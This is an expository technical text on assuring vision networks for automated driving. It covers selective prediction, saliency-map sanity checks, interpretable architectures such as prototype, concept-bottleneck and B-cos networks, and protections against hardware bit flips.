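Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong, and a rule rejects the 200 images with the most uncertain classifications. *ShiftGuard* (2026) calls the share of accepted images the coverage, which is 80% here, and the error rate among them the selective risk. If uncertainty is unrelated to errors, rejecting those images removes about 20 of the 100 errors, and the selective risk stays at about 10%. If 60 of the errors are among the rejected images, the selective risk falls to 5%. If every misclassified image ranked as more uncertain than every correctly classified one, rejecting the top 100 would remove all the errors.

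*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also uses generalized risk, the share of all images that the network answers and gets wrong. This risk is 8%, 4% and 0% in the three cases. The 8% figure shows that a network can make fewer errors just by answering less often.

A well-calibrated classifier can still rank images poorly by confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling does not change this ranking, so at any given coverage the system refuses the same images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) confirms that temperature scaling improves calibration without bringing the accuracy–coverage curve closer to its ideal, whereas ensembles improve the ranking. The curve falls further below the ideal as distribution shift increases, and the paper describes the classifiers as "over-confidently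 wrong".

Hein and colleagues measured a related trade-off, between refusing familiar images and accepting unfamiliar ones. A ROC curve plots these two rates against each other for every confidence threshold. The table shows one point on the curve for each CIFAR-10 network, at the threshold that refuses 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. None of the unfamiliar images belongs to a class the networks can name, so every accepted one is a wrong answer. The last column is for a network that they also trained to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence.

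| Unfamiliar images | Accepted, ordinary training | Accepted, noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 66.7% | 67.7% |

The noise training solved the easy cases without reducing accuracy, but it barely helped with photographs that resemble the training images. Such photographs matter more for a car, whose camera often records street scenes with something unusual in them and rarely records pure noise.

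Ensembles do not always fix this either. Ovadia and colleagues trained convolutional networks on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. Shortcuts are likely to cause a similar problem with images. If every member of an ensemble has learned to recognise cows by the grass, all of them will probably misclassify a cow on a beach in the same way, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look certain.

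Refusing to answer also helps only if what happens next is safer than acting on the wrong answer. A doctor can look at an ultrasound image that a network has declined to classify, but a car at 100 km/h has only its other sensors and its brakes. At 30 frames per second, a network that refuses 5% of images refuses 1.5 times per second on average, and a car that braked each time would be unusable. Isolated refusals matter little because another image arrives a thirtieth of a second later. But in fog the network may refuse every frame for several minutes, and stopping on a motorway in fog is itself dangerous.

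## Opaque reasoning, and networks built to be interpretable

When a network gives a wrong answer with high confidence, nothing in the car reacts at the time, so engineers have to work out afterwards what went wrong. Their failure analysis should establish the cause, the effect and the conditions under which the failure will recur. Suppose a car runs a stop sign because moisture has corroded a camera connector. The engineers use the cause to decide what to change, the effect to judge how urgent the change is, and the conditions (damp weather, older cars) to decide which other cars to recall and how to test the repair.

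Now suppose the camera works but the network misses the sign at dusk. The engineers can replay the image and log every calculation, roughly four billion multiplications for ResNet-50, and find no errors in the arithmetic. But they cannot tell from the log whether the low light, a sticker on the sign or the branches behind it caused the miss, so they cannot predict which other signs the network will miss. They can add the image to the training data and retrain, but that adjusts all the weights at once and may cause new misses elsewhere.

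Inspecting the weights doesn't help, because the effect of one filter's weights depends on the weights in other layers. For example, if engineers double a filter's weights and bias, and halve every weight that the next layer applies to its output, the network's answers don't change.

### Maps drawn after the decision

A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a decision. The simplest kind shows the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. For a ReLU network this is an accurate summary, apart from a bias term, because the network is linear around any given image. But Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that people can seldom make sense of the result. Other methods produce clearer maps, but these sometimes describe the network less accurately.

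Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for saliency methods. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives at each ReLU, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Maps of plain derivatives changed, as did those from GradCAM, which are coarser and computed from the last convolutional layer.

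In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, much as a sensible explanation would. They also ran an ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

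Methods that multiply the derivative by the pixel value have a related problem. An image of a white digit on a black background has pixel values of zero everywhere except on the digit's strokes, so multiplying those values by any derivatives, even random ones, produces a map in the shape of the digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. Its experiments used images with several objects and networks trained to classify only one of them, so the relevant object was known. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The original criticism of that method was therefore probably too harsh, although the 2021 paper accepts that a map must depend on the network it explains. The weight test has since become a routine check, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to its own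 design.

Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the network, not that the map is right. Engineers investigating a real failure can't easily check whether it is right, because they don't know in advance which object mattered. Even a correct map only shows where the evidence was. If it highlights the whole stop sign, the engineers still don't know whether the network relied on the colour, the outline or the word.

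### Comparing parts with stored examples

Some researchers have therefore built the explanation into the calculation that produces the answer. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a prototype network that compares parts of an image with stored parts of training images.

For a 224×224 image, the convolutional layers produce a 7×7 grid with a vector of features at each position. The network also stores ten prototypes for each class, which are vectors of the same length. It finds the squared distance *d*² between each prototype and each position in the grid, then converts it into a similarity:

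```
similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )
```

With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the image, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these values. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.5 to a stored head and 4.4 to a stored wing, both from that species.

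During training, the loss pulls each image's features towards a prototype of its own class and pushes them away from those of other classes. Developers then replace each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class. Each prototype therefore corresponds to a real photograph, and the program can display the part of the photograph that best matches the prototype. With 200 bird species, an assessor would have 2,000 such pictures to review.

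### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck network first predicts properties that people have named, called concepts, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turn an ordinary network into one by resizing a layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to predict its concept. This requires training images labelled for every concept.

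Take a stop-sign classifier with the concepts "octagon", "red" and "lettering". Suppose training has produced this final step:

```
score = 4 · octagon + 2 · red + 3 · lettering − 5
```

A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, and the car treats anything above 0.5 as a stop sign.

| Image | Octagon | Red | Lettering | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in daylight | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3.73 | 0.98 |
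| Same sign at dusk | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.43 |
| Dusk, "red" corrected to 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Dusk, "lettering" corrected to 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 0.92 |

The second row shows a sign the network missed. The network found the octagon but not the colour or the lettering, and correcting either value would have prevented the miss. Engineers can look for other dusk images with low values for "red" and "lettering", or change the final step so that a clear octagon counts for more. But they still cannot see why the value for "lettering" was so low, because the part of the network that predicts the concepts is an ordinary convolutional network.

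A user can make such corrections while the system is running, as *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes. This suits a radiologist who can see that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) found that, for the same number of corrections, choosing the right concepts to correct can reduce errors more than tenfold compared with the usual choice. Nobody can correct concepts 30 times a second in a moving car, so the benefit there is mostly for investigators.

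### An exact summary for each image

B-cos networks need neither stored parts nor concept labels. In each neuron, Böhle and colleagues scale the weights **w** to length 1 and multiply the usual weighted sum of the inputs **x** by a power of the cosine of the angle between **w** and **x**:

```
output = (w · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)
```

With *B* = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. With *B* = 2, an input of length 10 gives an output of 8.1 if the cosine is 0.9, but only 0.9 if the cosine is 0.3. The output is largest when the weights point in the same direction as the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

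For any one image, the cosines are fixed numbers, and each layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix *W*(**x**) for the whole network, with

```
class scores = W(x) · x
```

The design leaves out bias terms, so the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the class score. In an ordinary ReLU network, part of the score comes from biases and cannot be attributed to any pixel. A B-cos network also receives each colour value together with its complement (*r* and 1 − *r*, for example), because a black pixel would otherwise have the value zero and could not contribute. For the stop sign, engineers could plot one row of *W*(**x**) as a colour picture and see which parts of the sign added to its score.

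Böhle and colleagues tested whether the contributions fall in the right place by assembling nine images of different classes into a 3×3 grid and measuring how much of the positive contribution to each class came from its own image. Raising *B* improved this localisation considerably but eventually reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.8% with *B* = 1.25 to 92.4% with *B* = 2.5.

### The cost in accuracy

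| Design | Test | Standard network | Interpretable network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes on VGG19 (Chen and colleagues) | 200 bird species, cropped | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| Prototypes on ResNet-34 (Chen and colleagues) | 200 bird species, cropped | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| Concepts, both steps trained together (Koh and colleagues) | 200 bird species | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Concepts, steps trained independently (Koh and colleagues) | 200 bird species | 82.5% | 76.0% |
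| B-cos with *B* = 2 (Böhle and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% (ResNet-56) | 93.2% |

In most rows of the table, the interpretable networks lose little accuracy. The largest loss Chen and colleagues found was 3.5 percentage points, and summing the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%. Koh and colleagues' concept networks graded arthritis in knee X-rays slightly better than the standard network did. Larger B-cos networks exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

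These tests are easy for the designs, though, because birdwatchers already identify species by named parts such as the beak and wings, and each photograph shows only one bird. The table doesn't show whether the designs would work in a pedestrian detector, which has to find people of any size and posture who may be half hidden.

### Prototypes that match the wrong thing

A prototype explains a decision only if the image regions that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this is not always so. They changed pixel values in small areas of bird photographs by at most 8/255, too little for a person to notice. ProtoPNet had correctly matched a stored prototype of a head to the bird's head, but after the change it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with a very high similarity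 score. It still classified the species correctly, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

In their second experiment, which needed no attacker, they heavily compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species with JPEG, a difference that could arise if the images came from different sources. When they later removed the compression from a test image, its similarity to the prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions looked almost the same. The network had learned to use the compression as a clue to the species, a shortcut like the hospital's metal token. A safety engineer would most need the explanation to reveal such a shortcut, but it showed only two similar-looking bird parts.

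The display can also mislead because it marks a small rectangle, while in a deep network each position in the 7×7 grid depends on much or all of the image. The similarity may therefore come partly from something outside the rectangle. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) cites critics who propose locating the prototypes with different saliency methods, but the explanation would then again depend on a method that needs checking.

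*Birds look like cars* (2025) gives the most extreme example, a deliberately manipulated vision transformer that classifies bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing the birds with prototypes that are parts of cars. Nobody would build such a network by accident, but it shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. The paper describes this as an inherent flaw of the approach.

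Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about prototypes but do not reject them. Training on attacked or compressed images made the explanations more robust but somewhat reduced accuracy. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* also points to a fast way to prove the robustness of classifiers that choose the class of the nearest prototype. But the 2025 survey *This looks like what?* still lists prototype quality, the lack of standardised evaluation and safety in use among the open problems.

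### Concepts that carry extra information

Concept values are numbers, and a number can carry more than a yes or no. Suppose a sign classifier has to separate a triangular give-way sign from a round no-entry sign. Both are red, neither has lettering and neither is an octagon, so the three concepts cannot tell them apart. A network that trains both steps together can still do it by setting "octagon" to 0.02 for give-way signs and 0.10 for no-entry signs. Both values correctly mean "not an octagon", so measured concept accuracy is perfect. The final step can then compute

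```
no-entry score = 50 · octagon − 3
```

which is −2 for the first sign and 2 for the second. The explanation lists three harmless properties, while the decision rests on a code hidden in one of them. If an engineer now corrects "octagon" to exactly 0 for the no-entry sign, the score falls to −3 and a true correction produces a wrong answer.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that the network computes a separate internal value for each concept and applies a sigmoid to it. The usual loss trains this value to predict the concept but does not penalise any other information it carries, so the final step can learn to use that extra information. Developers can prevent this by training the final step independently, on the true yes-or-no labels. In Koh and colleagues' tests on birds, joint training reached 80.1% accuracy and independent training 76.0%,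 so some of that advantage may come from hidden information.

A network can also learn the wrong cues from its concept labels. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same 112 concept labels, chosen by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled that way, even in a photograph that hid the wings. A network can then predict wing colour by recognising a crow's head. This may help explain why *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. However, that paper relied on explanation methods applied after training, so its evidence has the weaknesses that Adebayo and colleagues exposed.

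*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a newer type of concept bottleneck model that deliberately lets through information the concepts do not capture, which weakens the claim that the concepts explain the answer. Other newer versions model how concepts depend on one another, so correcting "octagon" on a dim stop sign can also raise the score for "lettering". Developers can also convert a trained network into a concept bottleneck model with only a small set of concept labels. Some hybrid networks use conventional code instead of a learned concept to check the stop sign's octagonal shape.

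### What an exact summary omits

The B-cos summary cannot hide information in this way, since it accounts for the whole score. But an exact account of a score is not the same as its cause. Take a single B-cos neuron with *B* = 2, weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4):

```
inputs (3, 4):   weighted sum 3,  cosine 0.6,  output 1.8,  contributions 1.8 and 0
inputs (3, 0):   weighted sum 3,  cosine 1.0,  output 3.0,  contributions 3.0 and 0
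```

In the first case, the summary gives the second input a contribution of zero, but removing that input raises the output from 1.8 to 3 because the input had turned the input vector away from the weights. Similarly, glare beside a stop sign could lower the sign's score without appearing in the picture as evidence against it. Engineers would still have to change the image and rerun the network to find the cause of a miss. In B-cos transformers, the summary is also slightly incomplete because part of the score comes from the codes that mark each patch's position.

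Training time has become less of an obstacle. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts a trained network to a B-cos network by removing its biases, raising *B* from 1 to 2 and training it further. Compared with training from scratch, conversion reached the same accuracy 4.7 times as fast for a convolutional network and 9 times as fast for a transformer. *COMIX* (2025) combines B-cos layers with prototypes, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends the layers to networks that process graphs instead of images.

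### Whether certification needs interpretability

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of ProtoPNet's designers, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation added afterwards is a second, simpler model, and it misdescribes the original wherever the two differ. She also rejects the idea that interpretability must reduce accuracy, and the small differences in accuracy in the table above support her, at least for bird classification.

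Others would rely on measured performance. Levy and Perl's sampling scheme needs no access to the weights, and the FAA wants more attention to the finished model. Regulators have similarly approved drugs based on trial results before anyone knew how the drugs worked. Explanations also don't provide a failure rate, and a detector could miss too many pedestrians even if the explanation for each of its decisions were faithful.

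Performance evidence is strong at modest assurance levels, where developers can collect enough of it. It is weaker at the strictest levels, where no fleet could log enough failure-free hours, and it assumes that operation resembles the tests. Interpretability is supposed to help with both problems by revealing a bad rule before it causes an accident. But when Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression to plant such a rule, the prototypes did not reveal it. On present evidence, these architectures are useful for finding some faults, but a certifier would have little reason to accept their explanations in place of test results.

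EASA asks for explainability as well as learning assurance for performance. In its 2024 concept paper, it calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system. It defines the term as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on how the system produces its results. This definition does not require an interpretable architecture, and in its 2026 conference paper EASA says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

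The concept paper distinguishes two audiences for explanations. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough detail about the inside of the system to establish causal relationships between input and output, find the model's limits, detect bias and identify the kinds of input on which it performs poorly. A failure analysis requires close to the same information, and a saliency map that barely changes when the weights are random could hardly count as a reliable source of it. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations that help them anticipate and understand the system's actions. A pilot on final approach, for example, might need a short message that the camera has lost the runway edge, early enough to go around.

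## Hardware errors during computation, and partly redundant networks

The tests, proofs and explanations in the previous sections assume that the chip calculates the trained network's output correctly. But a soft error, such as a bit flipped by radiation, can corrupt a value without damaging the chip. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for such random hardware faults. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (Hari, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reports that a system at ASIL D must withstand at least 99% of hardware faults, with at most ten remaining failures per billion hours. A system at ASIL B must withstand at least 90%, with at most 100 remaining failures per billion hours.

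### What one flipped bit does

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is

```
(−1)^sign · 2^(exponent − 127) · (1 + fraction)
```

The weight 0.5 equals 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Flipped bit | Stored exponent | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 126 | −0.5 |
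| Top exponent bit | 254 | 1.7×10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 62 | 2.7×10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 127 | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 126 | 0.75 |

Most of these changes are harmless. For example, changing a weight to 2.7×10^−20 effectively deletes it, which shifts the scores only slightly. Flipping the top exponent bit, however, can be harmful.

Suppose the flip hits a first-layer filter. Where the pixel under the corrupted weight has a value of 0.6, the product is about 10^38. Rounding removes the filter's other, much smaller products from the sum. ReLU and max pooling let these huge numbers through. Every filter in the next layer reads the corrupted grid, so its output after ReLU is either huge or zero. After a few layers, the class scores depend almost entirely on the corrupted filter. If "empty road" then scores 3×10^36 and "pedestrian" scores −2×10^36, softmax gives "empty road" a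 probability of 1.

The numbers can also grow beyond 3.4×10^38, the largest value the format can hold. The computer then records infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Any test of whether NaN exceeds a threshold returns false, so a program that brakes when the pedestrian share exceeds 0.5 would not brake.

In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped one random bit in ResNet-50's weights for each test image. This made about 1.8% of the correct answers wrong, and flips of the top exponent bit caused 99.8% of these errors. Since each weight has 32 bits, more than half of the flips that hit the top exponent bit changed the answer. The other flips of that bit may have done less damage partly because a negative weight becomes hugely negative, and ReLU then sets the filter's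 output to zero.

A bit flip in a weight can affect every frame of a video until the program reloads the weight, while a flip in an intermediate result affects only one frame.

*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 5×10^−10 flips per bit per day in low Earth orbit. ResNet-50's 25 million weights occupy 800 million bits, so in unprotected memory a bit would flip about every two and a half days, and a weight's top exponent bit would flip about every 80 days. Radiation is much weaker on the ground, but a car maker has to consider flips across its whole fleet.

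Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, flipped bits at increasing rates in the weights and intermediate results of ResNet-50, stored as 16-bit numbers. Accuracy hardly changed up to one flip per billion bits. At one per 100 million, which corrupted only about four weight bits on average, most runs remained reasonably accurate but some collapsed. At one per ten million, most runs got almost every answer wrong. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) uses the term saturation point for the fault rate beyond which a network answers at random.

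### Lockstep processors and full duplication

Anti-lock brakes often use a lockstep processor, in which two processors execute the same code no more than two clock cycles apart. A circuit compares their outputs, and if they differ, the lockstep processor resets and the driver brakes without the anti-lock function. Doran and Veljanovska (2024), in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, explain why this doesn't suit an AI accelerator, a chip that performs many multiplications in parallel. Even a small accelerator has around 128 processing elements, and it makes little sense to shut down the whole safety function because one of them produced a wrong number. An automated car may also have no driver ready to take over during the reset.

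The alternative is to run the whole network twice and compare the results. Hari and colleagues put the overhead at 100%, which halves the number of images a chip can process in a given time. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, two runs on the same chip take 40, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds (30 frames per second). A second chip avoids the delay but adds cost and power consumption.

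Comparing two copies of a computation can reveal an error but not which copy is wrong. Triple redundancy solves this with a third copy and a majority vote. A program can instead use checkpointing and rollback. It saves its state at intervals, compares the two executions at each checkpoint, and returns to the last good checkpoint if they differ. The further back that checkpoint is, the more work the program has to repeat before its deadline. If the hardware has a permanent fault, the program may keep rolling back without making progress.

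Both copies also share any mistake the network has learned, whereas two differently trained networks might disagree.

### Checksums over convolutions

Hari and colleagues, who work for the chip maker NVIDIA, reduce the cost by exploiting the fact that convolution is linear. Adding up several filters and applying the result to an image gives the same numbers as applying the filters separately and adding up their outputs. The example uses two tiny filters and two windows of an image:

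```
                     window (2, 3)     window (1, 0)
filter (1, 4)             14                 1
filter (5, −2)             4                 5
checksum (6, 2)           18                 6
```

In each column, the two filter outputs add up to the checksum output. If a flipped bit turns the 14 into 30, the first column adds up to 34 instead of 18, and the program detects the error. A layer with 64 filters ideally needs only one additional filter for this check.

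The check cannot detect a corrupted input, because the filters and the checksum filter are applied to the same wrong value. Hari and colleagues therefore tried a combined check that adds up the input windows separately. In the example, the windows add up to (3, 3), and multiplying this by the checksum filter gives 24, which must equal the sum of all four outputs. This check doesn't need a larger convolution, and it catches an input that changes after the program has added it up. A single sum can't show where the error is, so the program has to rerun the layer.

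The combined check adds less than 1% to the arithmetic, but moving the data takes time. Hari and colleagues estimate that the check adds 6% to 23% to the running time of the convolutions in three common networks, which would allow at least 1.6 times the throughput of full duplication. These estimates are partly modelled. The check must run before ReLU because ReLU is not linear, but NVIDIA's optimised software performs the convolution and ReLU in one step, and the researchers could not modify its closed code. They timed the extra work separately and added it to the normal running time.

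The check on filters alone was slower, adding 42% to the running time of VGG16, because the accelerator processes filters in blocks and a few extra filters can require a new block. The overhead fell to 2% and 10% in two versions of the network from which developers had removed less useful filters.

The combined check detected every single-bit error that the researchers injected into a test layer. They also placed graphics processors in particle beams at two laboratories. With the chips' own error correction off, the filter-only check missed some errors, apparently caused by corrupted inputs, while the combined check missed none. With error correction on, the combined check again missed none, but this result is less certain because few errors occurred. The researchers excluded outputs that appeared to change after the check finished.

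All these tests used inputs with a value of 1 instead of camera images. That probably matters little for whole-number arithmetic, where the two sums must match exactly. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the sums differ slightly even without a fault, so developers have to set a tolerance. The check then misses small errors and sometimes raises false alarms.

### Limits on activation ranges

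Geissler and colleagues, mostly from Intel, use a simpler check that relies on the dangerous errors being very large. They run the intact network on many training images and record the lowest and highest output at selected points. In operation, additional layers compare each output with these limits. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the highest values were between 1 and 45 depending on the layer, so a value near 10^38 is easy to recognise.

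In ResNet-50, checking for values outside the limits caught 99.7% of the weight flips that led to a wrong answer and practically all such flips in intermediate results. False alarms were rare, but for flips in VGG16's intermediate results, about 18% of the alarms were for images that the network still classified correctly.

The program can then repair the value without rerunning anything. An earlier method, Ranger, replaces an excessive value with the upper limit, while clipping replaces it with zero. Zero works better for weight faults because a corrupted weight affects a whole output grid. Setting that grid to the upper limit leaves a strong false signal everywhere, whereas setting it to zero is roughly like removing one filter. When ten sign or exponent bits in the weights were flipped, at least half of the previously correct answers became wrong without protection, but only about 1% or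 less did with clipping. A new method that estimates the original value from the size of the error did about as well as clipping.

Geissler and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on 1,100 traffic-camera images in 11 classes, all of which the intact network classified correctly. They counted a confusion as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian classified as a car or as background. Bit flips in intermediate results most often led the network to answer "background", which is always critical. The most common critical confusion from weight faults was "pedestrian" to "car", and clipping removed more than 99% of these cases. It also removed more than 91% of the most common critical confusions caused by faults in intermediate results.

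These results apply to number formats with eight exponent bits. Many accelerators use 8-bit integers, where a flip can change a value by at most 128 steps. The damage is smaller, but the wrong value is more likely to stay within the limits. The limits depend on the training images, so an unusual but valid scene could exceed them and cause the program to erase correct information. The researchers saw no such case in their fault-free tests.

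They give no running times because their software handled some methods more efficiently than others. Doran and Veljanovska object that range checks need more memory traffic, since the program also has to load the limits. The extra traffic is probably small here, because each protection layer has only one pair of limits.

### Newer protections for memory, outputs and chips

Graphics processors often store 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data, typically enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Ko and colleagues use the same 16 check bits to protect the approximate size of each number instead of its exact bits. They divide all possible values into 16 ranges and give each of the eight 32-bit numbers in a block a four-bit range label. The memory controller uses the check bits to recover up to two wrong labels, then replaces each corrupted number with a typical value from the correct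 range.

This method can repair up to 64 flipped bits in a block without additional storage. The conventional scheme that Ko and colleagues compared it with detected over 99.99% of faults that corrupted up to 32 neighbouring bits, but could correct almost none of them. The method restores numbers only approximately and misses changes within a certain range, but such small changes rarely matter in neural networks. It protects only memory, so an accelerator needs a separate check for its multipliers.

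*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) leaves the main network unchanged and adds a small second network whose only input is the main network's class scores. When a digit classifier correctly recognises a 7, the scores for the other digits usually follow a particular pattern. In one example, a flipped bit in a weight made the classifier label a 5 as a 7, but the remaining scores still looked like those for a 5. The small network learns to recognise such mismatches from examples with and without flipped bits.

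On five convolutional networks, it missed 4.6% to 8.6% of the wrong answers caused by bit flips and increased the number of weights by only 0.3% to 1.1%. The researchers stored each weight as a 16-bit number between −32 and 32, so the errors tested were much smaller than 10^38.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Their rate ranged from 2.6% to 12.0% in a test where half of the examples were errors. In a car, nearly every frame is free of soft errors, so at 30 frames per second these rates would mean 0.8 to 3.6 false alarms per second. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and running the image again after an alarm, which would take a lot of computation at that frequency. They also used only images that the intact network classified correctly, so the results don't show how the small network responds when the intact network misclassifies an image.

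Tedeschi and colleagues designed an accelerator for satellites in which duplication is optional. Its array of multipliers is split into two halves. For ordinary work, such as filtering images of the Earth, the halves process different data. For critical work, such as avoiding a collision, both halves perform the same calculation at slightly different times, so a brief disturbance is less likely to affect both in the same way. If the results differ, the hardware returns to a slightly earlier point in the calculation and tries again. The small controller that directs the array is built in three copies, with a vote among their outputs.

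In simulations with 100,000 injected faults per test, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults produced a wrong result in the original accelerator, compared with about 0.2% in the protected one. Some of the remaining errors came from faults in the voting and error-correction circuits. Because the protected accelerator goes back only a short distance in the computation to recover, its throughput did not fall by half until faults reached a million per second, whereas restarting the whole job in software caused the same loss at 2,000 per second.

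The table lists the cost of each protection. The detection figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers injected different kinds of faults.

| Protection | Result in tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Combined checksum (Hari and colleagues) | All injected single-bit errors detected | 6–23% more time for convolutions, partly modelled |
| Range limits (Geissler and colleagues) | 99.7% or more of harmful flips detected in ResNet-50 | No comparable timings |
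| Range labels in memory (Ko and colleagues) | Up to 64 flipped bits repaired per 256-bit block | No additional storage |
| Small supervising network (Cano-Páez and colleagues) | 91–95% of wrong answers detected | 0.3–1.1% more weights, plus reruns after false alarms |
| Optional duplication (Tedeschi and colleagues) | About 96% fewer faulty runs | 15% more chip area; 48% less throughput when switched on |

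### A network with one protected path

Doran and Veljanovska protect only the calculations that a safety-relevant answer depends on. They regard a parking prohibition as not safety-critical, so a car can use that answer without further checks. A stop sign is safety-critical, and conventional code can check for its octagonal outline.

The partly redundant network is based on AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on German traffic signs. Its first layer applies 96 filters of 11×11 pixels in three colours to an image of 227×227 pixels. One of these filters becomes a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector with fixed weights, and the program runs this part of the layer redundantly. The remaining layers classify the image in the usual way, without redundancy, while a separate program looks for an octagon in the edges. The system accepts the answer "stop sign" only if that program finds one.

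To check the outline, the program measures the distance from the centre of the shape to its edge in every direction. For regular shapes, with the longest distance set to 1, this gives

| Outline | Peaks | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 0.50 |
| Square | 4 | 0.71 |
| Octagon | 8 | 0.92 |
| Circle | None | 1.00 |

A method called Symbolic Approximation (SAX) turns the resulting curve into a short string. It divides the curve into equal pieces, averages each piece and replaces each average with a letter for its height. With 16 pieces and two letters, an ideal octagon could become "babababababababa". Comparing this with a stored string takes little computation, and an assessor can follow every step.

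The check needs a large, clear image. On a sign 200 pixels wide, the corners are only about 8 pixels further from the centre than the middles of the sides, and on one 20 pixels wide the difference is less than a pixel. Doran and Veljanovska chose AlexNet for its relatively large input but call the size barely acceptable. All eight corners are visible in the curve they show for one real, slightly tilted stop sign, but they do not report how often the check succeeds on a set of signs.

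They also tested whether the fixed edge filter harms the classifier. Replacing the first of the 96 trained filters with it made no substantial difference to accuracy, but when they replaced each filter in turn, the network's confidence in "stop sign" varied considerably depending on which one they replaced. They then put the edge filter in place before training. The training software kept changing the filter's weights slightly, so they restored them after every batch or every pass through the data. Accuracy did not suffer, but they could not tell whether the other filters had learned to use the edges.

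### Repeating one multiplication at a time

In the protected part, the program performs each multiplication twice and compares the products. If they differ, it repeats only that operation, so a rollback takes almost no time. The program can protect additions in the same way. An error counter prevents endless repetition. Each mismatch raises the counter by a fixed amount, and each correct operation lowers it by one, to a minimum of zero.

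Suppose a mismatch adds 10 to the counter and the limit is 15. A single error raises the counter to 10, and ten correct operations bring it back to zero. Two errors in a row raise it to 20, so the program reports a failure. An isolated soft error therefore causes only a brief delay, while a persistent fault stops the calculation.

Doran and Veljanovska timed the method on all 96 filters of the first layer, on a desktop computer:

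| Calculation | Time |
|---|---|
| First layer in TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning program | 0.05 s |
| First layer in their Python program, single multiplications | 301.91 s |
| The same with duplicated multiplications | 648.87 s |
| Octagon check, simple version | 1.942 s |

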